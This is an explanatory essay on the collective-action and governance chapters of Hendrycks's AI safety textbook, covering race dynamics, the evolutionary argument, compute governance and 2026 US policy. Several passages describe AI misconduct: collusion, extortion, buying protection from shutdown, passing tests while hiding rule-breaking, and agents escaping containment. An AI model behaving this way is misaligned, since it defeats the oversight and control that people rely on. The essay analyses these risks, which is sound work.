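The economic incentives that shape AI systems depend partly on what a company's rivals do. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* covers this in "Collective Action Problems", its longest chapter at 84 pages. In a collective action problem, each party chooses rationally, but the result is worse for all of them. One of its examples is a redwood forest in California whose trees average more than 350 feet. Growing so tall uses up resources and makes a tree more likely to break. If all the trees were 200 feet shorter, each would get just as much sunlight, but a single tree that stopped growing early would stand in the shade.

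Hendrycks argues that work on individual AI systems can't remove collective action problems, because they can arise even if every AI is loyal and every operator means well.

### Two developers

Suppose two companies are about to release new models, and each can either finish its safety tests or skip them. If both finish, each gets a payoff of 3. If both skip, they divide the market in much the same way but with more dangerous products, and each gets 1. If only one skips, it reaches customers first and gets 5, while the other gets 0.

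| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A skips | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B tests, company A gets 5 by skipping and 3 by testing. If B skips, A gets 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. Skipping is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so both skip and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both tested. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither can do better by changing only its own choice. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the textbook introduces with two burglars who can each confess or stay silent. The table leaves out the public, who would also suffer if the models were unsafe.

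Companies usually face each other more than once, so they can retaliate. Let $\delta$, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Suppose each company tests until the other skips, and from then on skips forever. A company that always tests gets

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \cdots = \frac{3}{1-\delta},$$

while one that skips now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

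$$5 + \delta + \delta^2 + \cdots = 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Testing is at least as good when $3 \ge 5(1-\delta) + \delta$, which simplifies to $\delta \ge \tfrac12$. With $\delta = 0.9$, testing is worth 30 and skipping 14. With $\delta = 0.4$, testing is worth 5 and skipping about 5.7.

The discount factor also depends on how likely a next round is. A company that values next year's profits at 90% of this year's, but sees only an even chance of the rivalry lasting that long, has a discount factor of 0.45. Threats of retaliation therefore work poorly in a race that one company might win outright. If both companies know which round is the last, the threat fails completely. Neither has a reason to test in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first.

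Secrecy weakens the threat too. If a company can skip its tests for two rounds before its rival finds out, the condition becomes $3 \ge 5 - 4\delta^2$, so the discount factor must be at least 0.71.

A high discount factor makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each company expects the other to skip in every round, skipping is still the best reply. Hendrycks warns against the common belief that repetition is enough because "nice" and "forgiving" strategies always win. This belief comes largely from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which strategies for the repeated game played one another. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, often won.

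Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in a match. Over six rounds with the payoffs above, it gets 5 against a company that always skips, which gets 10. But two companies playing tit-for-tat get 18 each, while two that always skip get 6 each. Tit-for-tat has a higher average than always skipping if more than one in nine of its partners also play it, and a lower average if fewer do.

Other strategies use extortion, mostly copying their partner but defecting now and then, rarely enough that the partner still does best by cooperating. Such strategies do badly against each other, so they persist only while they are rare. Hendrycks treats extortion by AI as unlikely but potentially immense in scale. For example, an AI might threaten to create conscious digital minds and torture them. An AI that cared impartially about all conscious beings might give in to a threat that most people would ignore,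 so good values could make a system easier to exploit.

### When caution is stable

The dilemma depends on the payoff of 5 for skipping tests while a rival runs them. Suppose that payoff were only 2, because a disaster caused by the company's model would ruin the company too. Each company would then do best to test if the other tests (3 against 2) and to skip if the other skips (1 against 0). This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all help. Both companies testing is now a Nash equilibrium even in a single round, although both skipping is still one too.

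In a stag hunt, the best choice depends on trust. If $q$ is the probability that the rival will test, testing is worth $3q$ on average and skipping is worth $2q + (1-q)$, so testing is better when $q$ is above one half. Two companies that both wanted to be careful could still skip their tests because each doubted that the other would test.

In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, companies have no incentive to keep a promise to be careful unless there is a penalty for breaking it, whereas in a stag hunt it may be enough for each company to see that the others are keeping theirs. Hendrycks usually describes AI races as prisoner's dilemmas, but he also suggests that the United States and China might find cooperation to be in their own interest if they understood the risks better, which implies that they may already be in a stag hunt without knowing it. Nobody has measured the payoffs, and they probably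 differ between companies, since some developers take the danger to themselves more seriously than others.

However, a shared danger doesn't guarantee caution. In the textbook's "attrition" model, two companies compete for a prize by accepting risk, and the one willing to accept more risk wins unless catastrophe occurs. If the catastrophe would be as bad for a company as the prize is good, the model predicts that both will accept up to a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe through three such races would be about 30%. The model is very simple and assumes two equally well-informed competitors, so these figures aren't forecasts. Hendrycks thinks real companies could do worse, because those that underestimate the risk are the most likely to stay in the race.

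### Many developers

The more companies there are, the less each one's caution affects its own outcome. Suppose ten companies can each spend 3 units on safety, and each company that does makes all ten better off by 1 unit. If all of them spend, each gets $10 - 3 = 7$. A company that stops while the other nine continue gets 9. If nobody spends, everyone gets 0, and a company that starts alone gets $1 - 3 = -2$. Each company is 2 units better off not spending, whatever the others do, so all ten stop.

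Retaliation is also harder to target in a larger group. If one of two companies skips tests and the other retaliates by doing the same, this punishes only the company that skipped first. Among ten companies, it also hurts the eight that kept their word. Larger agreements are also more likely to fail. If each company independently has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement for a year, two companies both keep it about 90% of the time, but ten all keep it only about 60% of the time. A few free riders do little harm to a public good such as clean air, but they matter far more if one reckless developer can cause a catastrophe.

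Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to companies that replace staff with AI for fear of falling behind, and to countries that automate their defences. He also argues that people could not solve such problems by handing them to AI, because an AI that represented a fishing company would have the same incentive to overfish as the company.

One remedy is to change the payoffs through social norms or laws. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, communities looked down on those who ignored health measures. In the example of the ten companies, a fine of more than 2 units for not spending on safety would make spending the better choice for each of them.

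### How cooperation arises, and how it can backfire

The 2022 course presented cooperative AI as a research area within systemic safety. Hendrycks is more cautious in the textbook. He still wants AIs to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but he describes five mechanisms that produce cooperation and finds a danger in each. In the table, $c$ is the cost of helping and $b$ is the benefit of the help.

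| Mechanism | Condition | A danger with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity: helping someone who may return the favour | $w > c/b$, where $w$ is the chance of meeting again | AIs trade favours with each other and ignore people |
| Indirect reciprocity: helping to gain a good reputation | $q > c/b$, where $q$ is the chance of knowing another's reputation | AIs threaten people's reputations, or cultivate ruthless ones of their own |
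| Group selection: cooperative groups beat others | $b/c > 1 + n/m$, for $m$ groups of at most $n$ members | AIs are loyal to their own group and hostile to people |
| Kin selection: helping relatives | $r > c/b$, where $r$ is the degree of relatedness | AIs favour copies and variants of themselves |
| Institutions: rewards and penalties from outside | Cooperating pays better than defecting | AIs corrupt the institution or collude inside it |

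In direct reciprocity, if an AI gives up 2 units to do a favour and the favour it gets back is worth 10, it gains from helping when the chance of meeting again is above 20%. But if people can only offer favours worth 2 units or less, it doesn't gain from helping them, however likely they are to meet again. Direct reciprocity would then give an AI that gains little from dealing with people no reason to cooperate with them, even if it cooperated well with other AIs.

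Reciprocity could also divide people. After a disaster caused by AI, countries might agree to shut down all autonomous systems. A powerful AI could then offer rewards to whichever country protected it first. Each country that accepted would make the AI more likely to prevail, which would give the next country more reason to switch sides.

Several of these dangers are forms of collusion, which Hendrycks was already worried about in 2022. The remedy he proposed then, a disposition to help strangers, would still apply to kin and group selection, where the danger is favouring insiders.

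Institutions differ from the other mechanisms in that people design them deliberately. The textbook borrows an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Suppose two countries each get 5 from peace. One that attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 10 and the neighbour loses 100, while a war that both start costs each of them 50. Attacking is better either way. Now suppose a peacekeeping force takes 15 from a lone aggressor and 200 from each side in a war. Attacking a peaceful neighbour then pays −5 and fighting an aggressive one pays −250, so peace is better either way. (The textbook's own table for the case without peacekeepers puts peace at 105, by adding 100 for profit. With that number, mutual peace is already stable and there is no dilemma to solve.)

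Hendrycks suggests that some AIs could police others, because people may not be strong enough to do it alone. People would then depend on those AIs, which might secretly serve their own interests.

Developers can also promise to cooperate. In its charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious developer with compatible values that comes close to building AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. Such a promise is hard to keep when it conflicts with the developer's interests.

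### Why bargaining fails

Conflict wastes resources, so there is usually some deal that both sides should prefer to it. In the textbook's example, a customer trips in a shop and sues the owner for $40,000, with a 60% chance of winning. Going to court costs each side $10,000. On average the customer would gain

$$0.6 \times 40{,}000 - 10{,}000 = 14{,}000$$

dollars, and the owner would lose

$$0.6 \times 40{,}000 + 10{,}000 = 34{,}000.$$

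Any settlement between these amounts is better for both of them than a trial. Bargaining theory gives two main reasons why people still end up in court or at war.

The first is bad information. Suppose the customer believes they have a 90% chance of winning and the owner believes that chance is 30%. The customer then expects $26,000 from a trial and the owner expects to lose only $22,000, so no settlement satisfies both. AI could make such disagreements more common between countries, because they can't easily judge how powerful a rival's next model will be or how reliably an automated weapon will work. Each side also has reasons to bluff, which makes honest statements harder to believe.

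The other reason is that one side may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger country has a 60% chance of winning a war now, but its rival's progress in AI will reduce that to 30% within a few years. Fighting now is worth $60 - 10 = 50$ to the stronger country. Later, the rival could expect $70 - 10 = 60$ from a war and would accept nothing less, which would leave the stronger country with 40. A permanent division of 55 to 45 would be better for both than fighting now. But nobody could hold the rival to that division once the balance of power had changed, so the stronger country has a reason to attack early.

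A first-strike advantage creates the same difficulty, because each side fears that the other will strike first. Some prizes are also hard to share. Hendrycks imagines an AI training system that would let its owner dominate the world. Dividing its computing power among several countries might leave none of them better off than they were with their existing systems. One side can sometimes pay the other to give up its claim, but few payments would compensate a country for being dominated.

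Even if AI made everyone rich, conflict might continue because people would still compete for status and relative power, which are always scarce.

### The evolutionary argument

In the last part of the chapter, Hendrycks considers which kinds of AI would spread if competition went on for a long time. The course had a lecture on selection pressures by early 2023. That March, Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, presented the argument at length to a wide audience. Hendrycks and colleagues included a short version in their survey of catastrophic risks later that year, and the textbook has a revised one. The argument has five steps:

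1. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others.
2. AI development meets these conditions.
3. Competition can make selection strong enough to override what developers intend.
4. Strong selection favours selfish traits.
5. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to be selfish, and people could lose control of them once they are more capable than people.

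The conditions in the first step (variation, retention and differences in fitness) come from the biologist Richard Lewontin and don't depend on genes. "Fitness" here means only how much something spreads. An 18th-century French tune survives today as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" because people kept copying and adapting it while they forgot many others. The Price equation describes such changes:

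$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, z) + \mathbb{E}_\omega(\Delta z).$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average of some trait in a population and $\omega$ is relative fitness, the number of successors an individual has compared with the average. The first term on the right is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more successors. The second is the average change in the trait between an individual and its successors, weighted by relative fitness.

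For example, suppose half of all AI agents will break rules when it benefits them ($z = 1$) and half won't ($z = 0$). If companies make 1.5 copies of each rule-breaker for every copy of a rule-follower, the relative fitnesses are 1.2 and 0.8. The covariance is then $0.5 \times 1.2 - 0.5 = 0.1$, and the share of rule-breakers rises from 50% to 60% in one generation. If retraining turned one in six of the new rule-breakers into rule-followers, the second term would be −0.1 and the share wouldn't change. Whether the share rises or falls depends on which agents people copy and how well they can correct them, which the equation doesn't determine.

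AI development meets the three conditions. Companies and users adapt models for different purposes, new models reuse the data and designs of old ones, and developers imitate whatever succeeds. But as Hendrycks points out, web browsers also meet the conditions, and they have become faster and more secure as a result. The argument therefore depends mainly on its third and fourth steps.

For the third, Hendrycks cites the history of the field. Earlier programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, and developers gave up this transparency for the better performance of neural networks. In the textbook he adds that OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later took on investors, and that Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to put safety first, also came to sell its models. He notes that no company had to go out of business for this to happen, because researchers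 expected to lose and changed course. This is good evidence of competitive pressure, but it fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which players change their plans to avoid losses they foresee, better than it fits natural selection, which needs no foresight.

Hendrycks also makes the third step conditional. In one of the 2023 paper's two stories, a single trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and dominates the market, so its intentions determine what AIs are like. He thinks this is very unlikely, but acknowledges that unprecedented coordination could have the same effect.

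The fourth step starts from the advantages of having fewer scruples. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option available to an agent that must never break it, plus others. Similarly, an AI that is hard to switch off is more likely to remain in use, and one that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. The textbook compares this to a group of foxes that share their food. In a famine, a fox that steals from the common store will leave more surviving young than the others, and if its young inherit the habit, the sharing eventually stops.

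Whether influential AIs will be selfish depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks defines it as spreading one's own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. In the 2023 paper, an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. A mechanical loom was selfish by that standard too, so the conclusion that influential AIs will be selfish is close to certain but not very alarming. Elsewhere in the paper, "selfish" means having "no motivation to cooperate with humans". That would be alarming, but it doesn't follow from companies buying labour-saving machines.

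In the paper, Hendrycks replies to several hopeful ideas, including the idea that more intelligent AIs would also be more moral. He answers that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AIs act on them. If each condition independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all three would be about 51%.

The textbook adds a danger that the paper had not developed: selection can favor parts of a system even when this harms the whole. In many species, mitochondrial genes pass only from mothers to their young, so a mutation in them that produces more daughters can spread even if it harms the organism's other genes. Similarly, if an AI divides a goal among several sub-agents, one of them might gain resources for its own task and take over the other sub-agents. This gives an evolutionary explanation for the "intrasystem goals"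 that the course had taught under alignment.

### The breeder objection

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on a comparison with animal breeding, in which human selection has produced friendly dogs. Boudry (2025), in an essay of the same name, agrees that natural selection tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. But the two philosophers dispute whether AI development is similar enough to natural selection for the same to apply to AI. They treat this as a matter of degree. The more that intelligent agents direct a process towards their own ends, the less Darwinian it is, and developers choose which AIs to copy with particular purposes in mind.

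An article from Human Progress argues that most dog breeds are meek because owners usually put down dogs that attack people, or don't breed from them. On this view, only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. In the talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs*, Boudry concluded that AIs are unlikely to become selfish even in a highly competitive race.

The objection shows that the fourth step does not hold as a general rule. If AIs are selected for obedience, the covariance between selfishness and fitness in the Price equation becomes negative. Hendrycks seems to accept this possibility, since one of the textbook's remedies is to select against the most harmful AIs and in favour of those that faithfully help people. His disagreement with Boudry and Friederich is therefore about what will happen by default.

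But breeders can select only for traits they can see, a problem the 2023 paper discusses. Societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without getting rid of them, because some people behave well only when they might be caught. A capable AI, unlike a dog, might do the same during tests. Suppose half of all agents are rule-followers, 40% are rule-breakers that a test can detect, and 10% are rule-breakers that pass it. Developers discard every agent that fails. If the hidden rule-breakers keep their 1.5-fold advantage in use, they will make up about 92% of agents after ten generations.

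Breeders also don't always want docility. People have bred dogs to guard and to fight, and an army might want an AI that is aggressive towards others but obedient to its owner. A kennel wouldn't usually go bankrupt for breeding gentle dogs, whereas an AI company might lose its customers to a less scrupulous rival. But customers also punish companies that cheat them, so competition can favour honest AIs where people can recognise honesty. The evolutionary argument is therefore weak as a prediction about all AIs, but stronger as a warning about harmful traits that are profitable and hard to detect.

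Refuting the evolutionary argument wouldn't show that advanced AI is safe. Boudry later distinguished it from the argument that nearly any goal gives a capable agent reason to seek power, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He thinks the power-seeking argument rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. But that argument doesn't depend on evolution, so the comparison with dogs doesn't count against it.

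### The 2026 calls to pace AI development

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies described their own situation in much the same terms as the textbook. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,171 signatures, up from the 1,134 reported on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, a co-author of the 2021 paper on the four pillars and now chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

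The signatories wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control. Society may need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of AI development. They want the ability to slow down if that becomes necessary, though ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented their statement as a call to slow down now.

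Their account fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, because a company that slows down alone gets 0 in either game. The games differ in what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals would slow down, and the statement doesn't settle that. Support from company leaders doesn't settle it either. Stephanie Chan, one of the signatories, commented that many prominent people in AI, including Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, have publicly backed the ability to slow down. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to slow down together, since it prefers 3 to 1, and it could sincerely call for this while planning to cheat. A more revealing test would be whether companies accept inspections that could expose their own cheating.

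Schulman hoped the statement would help create "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed, and that companies would begin designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Such common knowledge could be enough in a stag hunt, where each company only needs to believe that the others will probably be careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would have to come with monitoring and penalties. The tools the signatories want could help in both cases, by letting companies see that their rivals are keeping an agreement and by shortening how long cheating can go unnoticed.

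Automated research makes agreement harder in other ways. If a few months' lead could decide the race, the future matters less and the threat of later retaliation is a weaker deterrent. A country that expects to fall behind also has less reason to trust a deal that its rival could break once it is ahead. Both are reasons to build the tools before anyone has such a lead.

The statement partly supports both sides of the evolutionary debate. Boudry and Friederich can point out that the people who build AI see the danger and want to direct the process, as breeders would. Hendrycks can reply that the same people say their companies can't slow down alone.

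## Governance

The employees who signed the July 2026 statement wanted a government to help control the pace of AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors left that kind of remedy to others in their 2021 paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, though they called policy and governance work "integral to safe deployment". They thought technical researchers could still help regulators, who can set stricter and less intrusive standards once ready-made safety methods exist. They didn't expect regulation to be enough by itself, since governments almost always wait for a catastrophe before making strong safety rules.

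The 2022 course had no governance section. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* ends with a 49-page chapter on governance. Its nine major contributors, the most of any chapter, include the governance researchers Jonas Schuett, Robert Trager and Lennart Heim. In the chapter, governance means all the rules and processes that coordinate behaviour, including company by-laws and professional norms as well as laws.

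### Growth and jobs

Early on, the chapter discusses how much AI might speed up economic growth. According to one theory, growth depends on population because more people have more ideas, and better technology supports more people. This loop stopped accelerating in the mid-twentieth century because birth rates fell. AI that could do research might restart it, since companies can copy software much faster than people can raise and train children. Some studies suggest that the world economy could then grow more than ten times as fast as it does now.

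Hendrycks leaves the question open. Land and energy are limited, new ideas may get harder to find, and industries may adapt slowly, as they did to electric power. The tasks that AI can't do may also hold back the rest. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on a product 100 times faster, while people do the other 10% at their old speed. The job then takes

$$0.1 + \frac{0.9}{100} = 0.109$$

of the original time, so output rises about ninefold. Making the AI ten times faster again would raise it only to about tenfold.

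Past inventions destroyed some jobs and created others. Hendrycks doubts that this would continue with AI that could do every task as cheaply as a person, because it could do the new jobs too. In one model he cites, wages keep growing for a long time and collapse only when machines can fully replace labour. If that model is right, rising wages are not evidence against a later collapse.

### Wide or restricted access

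The best case for restricting powerful models is that nobody can take back a model once its files are public, and a single malicious user may be enough. Suppose each person with access independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with it. With 500 vetted users, the overall chance is 0.05%. With 500,000 users it is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{500{,}000} \approx 39\%.$$

Defenders would have the same model, but some abilities favour attackers. Even if AI sped up vaccine development, a new pathogen could kill many people before the vaccine reached them. Secrecy also has precedents. In the 1930s, published research on nuclear chain reactions prompted a Nazi programme to build a bomb.

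The best argument for wide access is that it prevents a monopoly. A government or company that kept the strongest AI to itself could use it for surveillance and censorship, and might entrench its own values permanently. Restrictions can create this danger, and they also slow useful research. They may also fail to keep criminals out. Hendrycks points out that a model with poor security is in effect open-source, because somebody will probably steal or leak it, and thieves would then have access that honest users lack.

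He suggests "structured access" as a compromise. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, checks who its customers are and limits what they can do, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020. This helps against malicious members of the public but does little about concentrated power, because the developer still decides who gets access. The case for restriction depends a good deal on the ability in question. It is strong where attackers have a lasting advantage, as they may in biology, and weaker where people can protect themselves with the same tools.

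Power could also be concentrated in one AI or spread among many. An AI far stronger than all others would face no competition, but a single fault in it could cause a catastrophe. Many AIs of similar strength could restrain one another, unless they colluded. Hendrycks thinks collusion is more likely when the parties are few and similar, can communicate freely and interact repeatedly. By that standard, a thousand agents running on copies of one model would offer little of the protection expected from a variety of AIs.

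### Company structure

According to the chapter, an ordinary American corporation must maximise value for its shareholders, whereas a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic can also pursue a public goal. A board of directors can replace the chief executive, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose board members. For assurance, meaning evidence that these arrangements work, Hendrycks describes internal auditors who report directly to the board, and outside checks such as third-party audits and rewards for people who find faults.

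The chapter's details quickly became outdated. One of its examples of innovative governance is OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, with profits above the cap going to its nonprofit parent. OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The chapter's general advice to look at who can overrule a company's managers is still good, but it also helps to ask who can change the governance arrangement itself.

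### National tools

| Tool | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Experts write down best practice, which governments can make compulsory | Industry may have too much influence on them |
| Regulation | An agency sets and enforces binding rules | The agency may lack staff or serve the companies it regulates |
| Liability | Developers pay for harm their AI causes | No company could pay for a catastrophe |
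| Targeted taxes | A tax on AI pays for safety work, disaster relief or redistribution | Companies lobby against it |
| Public ownership | The public gets the profits and bears the risks | The government gains control of powerful AI |
| Resilience | Society prepares for attacks and accidents, partly by using AI for defence | Attackers may find another way |
| Information security | Developers protect their models from theft | Well-resourced states may still get through |

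Liability doesn't depend on a capable regulator, but it gives companies too little reason to prevent damage they couldn't pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. (The chapter estimates that a pandemic that killed one person in 100 would cause tens of trillions of dollars in damages.) A precaution that halved the chance would be worth $250 billion to society on average, but only $5 billion to the company, which can't lose more than it has. If the precaution cost $20 billion, the company would have no financial reason to take it. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, though no insurer could pay $50 trillion either. Liability also does little to deter developers who expect their AI to be harmless.

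Hendrycks recommends combining the tools because they have different weaknesses. He also warns that a careful country might fall behind a reckless one. Export controls on chips and easier immigration for researchers could help the careful country keep up, but policies aimed at beating a rival can increase tension and make cooperation harder.

### International agreements

Hendrycks asks four questions about any treaty on AI: whether AI can defend against other AI, whether countries can verify compliance, whether a single violation would be catastrophic, and whether a few countries can control production. The answers affect what the treaty could contain. For instance, many treaties attract members by including escape clauses or light penalties, but a treaty that had to prevent every violation could include neither.

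He uses aviation as a model for governing civilian AI. The International Civil Aviation Organization leaves enforcement to national regulators but checks that they have proper procedures, and the United States can close its airspace to countries that violate the standards. Countries could similarly deny chips or market access to AI companies from places with poor regulation.

Military AI is harder to govern. Governments could try to stop it from spreading, as they have with nuclear weapons, but the countries that already had it would go on competing. Extra warheads add little to a country's security, whereas extra investment may keep making AI more capable. Governments could inspect one another, although inspectors might need the right to enter any site in a country. They could also give one organisation a monopoly on the largest computations, an idea some people call a "CERN for AI" after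 the European physics laboratory. Hendrycks considers this a much easier route to safe AI, provided that the organisation has the right mission. That condition is important because the monopoly would create the same concentration of power that he warns about when he discusses access.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) explores similar institutions, two of them based on the nuclear inspection agency and the non-proliferation treaty. He describes how controls on computing hardware could help implement them.

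### Compute governance

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Hendrycks thinks compute is the easiest of these to govern because it is physical, excludable and quantifiable.

A chip is a physical object, so it can't be downloaded or be in two places at once. One of the machines used to make advanced chips costs $200 million and takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship, so it is hard to move in secret. Few companies supply compute, which makes it excludable, meaning that some people can keep others from using it. In 2023 the Taiwanese company TSMC made the vast majority of advanced AI chips, using machines from an industry led by the Dutch company ASML. This concentration allowed the United States to cut off China's supply of the best chips in 2022. Data centres also replace their chips often, so a rule about new chips soon affects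 most of the computing power in use.

Finally, regulators can count calculations. By contrast, 25 gigabytes of data could be all the text of Wikipedia or somebody's photo album. The number of operations used to train a model is roughly

$$C = N \times r \times u \times t,$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $r$ is the number of operations each can perform per second, $u$ is the share of that speed achieved in practice and $t$ is the training time in seconds. For 10,000 chips that can each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second and achieve 40% of that for 30 days, $C$ is about $10^{25}$. The European Union's AI Act uses this number as a threshold, as BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* explains. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more must report safety test results and serious incidents.

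A thousand such chips would reach the same total in 300 days, so a limit on training operations and a limit on chips can apply to different developers. The chapter blurs this distinction by suggesting a threshold for models in operations per second, which measures hardware speed rather than the total computation used to train a model.

Compute is also only a proxy for danger. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that once needed $10^{25}$ operations would need an eighth as many after three years, putting it below the threshold but leaving it just as dangerous. Hendrycks acknowledges that efficiency could undermine compute governance, and that some systems that can design chemical weapons already need little compute.

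Governments could keep a register of chip sales, or require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers. Hendrycks also discusses security modules inside chips that would reveal the chips' location, though such modules did not exist when he wrote. According to BlueDot's article, the United States and China would both have to accept such mechanisms before using them to verify an agreement.

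### Government access to models in 2026

The chapter describes standards as voluntary unless a government makes them compulsory, and says that laws give agencies the power to regulate. American policy in 2026 differed from both descriptions. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before release. Just Security noted that the order disclaims mandatory licensing and cites no statute that would permit it.

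Later that month the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5, a move the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the administration revoked public access to the model because of security fears, and the supposedly voluntary order had in practice created a licensing system. OpenAI then initially released GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, but said this shouldn't become "the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but kept it secret (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

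The chapter's list of tools has held up well, since it includes both tests before release and limits on who can use a model. Its account of how regulation fails is more dated. Hendrycks worried mainly about agencies that are too weak or captured by companies, whereas critics in 2026 also feared a government with too much power over companies. The James Madison Institute warned that an administration that controls a developer's access to revenue can extract concessions, including limits on speech. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government had acted more because of its feud with Anthropic than out of alarm at the model. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* made the more traditional objection that licensing can protect established companies from new ones.

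These are good reasons for published rules and a right of appeal, but they don't show that a government should never block a release. Transformer's writer thought the government should have that power, but objected to the arbitrary way it had used it.

The ban also qualifies the case for compute governance. Hendrycks contrasts compute with data and algorithms, which are hard to withhold from anyone. But a developer can also withhold a finished model, as long as it stays on the developer's servers. A government that can order the developer to cut off users doesn't need to control those users' chips, though this won't work once the model's files are public.

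*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) was also a little too pessimistic about what moves governments. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that officials' attitudes changed after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks. The announcement had some of the effect that the 2021 paper expected from a catastrophe.

### A bill before Congress

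On 23 July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House with four cosponsors, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It came from a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that blocking state laws would make it do more harm than good.

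The draft also included a voluntary federal programme for testing models and a duty to disclose mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The FRONTIER Act includes only the part on overseeing the leading developers. Its sponsors introduced it seven weeks after the draft, which is fast for Congress, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes.

The chapter's tools include independent audits and public reports. Its warning about under-resourced regulators also applies here, because someone has to enforce such rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same point about another proposal, which would require government assessment. That requirement would have force only if CAISI, the federal agency that tests AI models, had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The institute also questions whether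 private assessors are necessary, since there are only about five leading developers and the government might assess them faster and more independently.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act quoted by Capitol Releases wanted a competitive market of independent verifiers who are held accountable for results. Such a market would need a way to stop developers from choosing the most lenient verifier. The chapter recommends outside audits but doesn't address this problem.

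It also does not discuss a duty to report accidents, which has become more pressing. After several AI agents escaped their containment, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting, with powers to investigate serious incidents.

The chapter's hopeful view of international summits has held up less well. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how such meetings shifted their focus from safety to investment, national sovereignty and AI adoption. It does, however, report an emerging consensus that developers should publish and follow safety frameworks, which the chapter had described as the practice of only a few organisations.

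### Governance in other curricula

Hendrycks puts governance last. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), an online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, puts it fourth of nine chapters, before the technical ones. Hendrycks opens with a list of actors and tools, while Martinet, Grey and Cizem begin the Atlas chapter, *Governance*, with three problems: models develop unexpected abilities, people find harmful uses for them after release, and the technology spreads quickly. They then ask whether people can measure and control a possible target of regulation, and whether it has much effect on the danger; compute meets all three criteria.

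This order is easier for newcomers because they learn what a tool is for before studying it. It also gives them a way to judge tools that neither book covers. But Martinet and his co-authors leave out military AI, so their readers miss the hardest international problem that Hendrycks covers.

BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*, a free 40-hour course, relies more on discussion. The course outline in BlueDot's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* includes a unit on contested questions, such as how to handle models whose files are public and when, if ever, to slow development. Hendrycks's chapter would prepare a student well for the debate over public models, but it has no section on slowing development.

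## The argument for broadening ML safety and its reception

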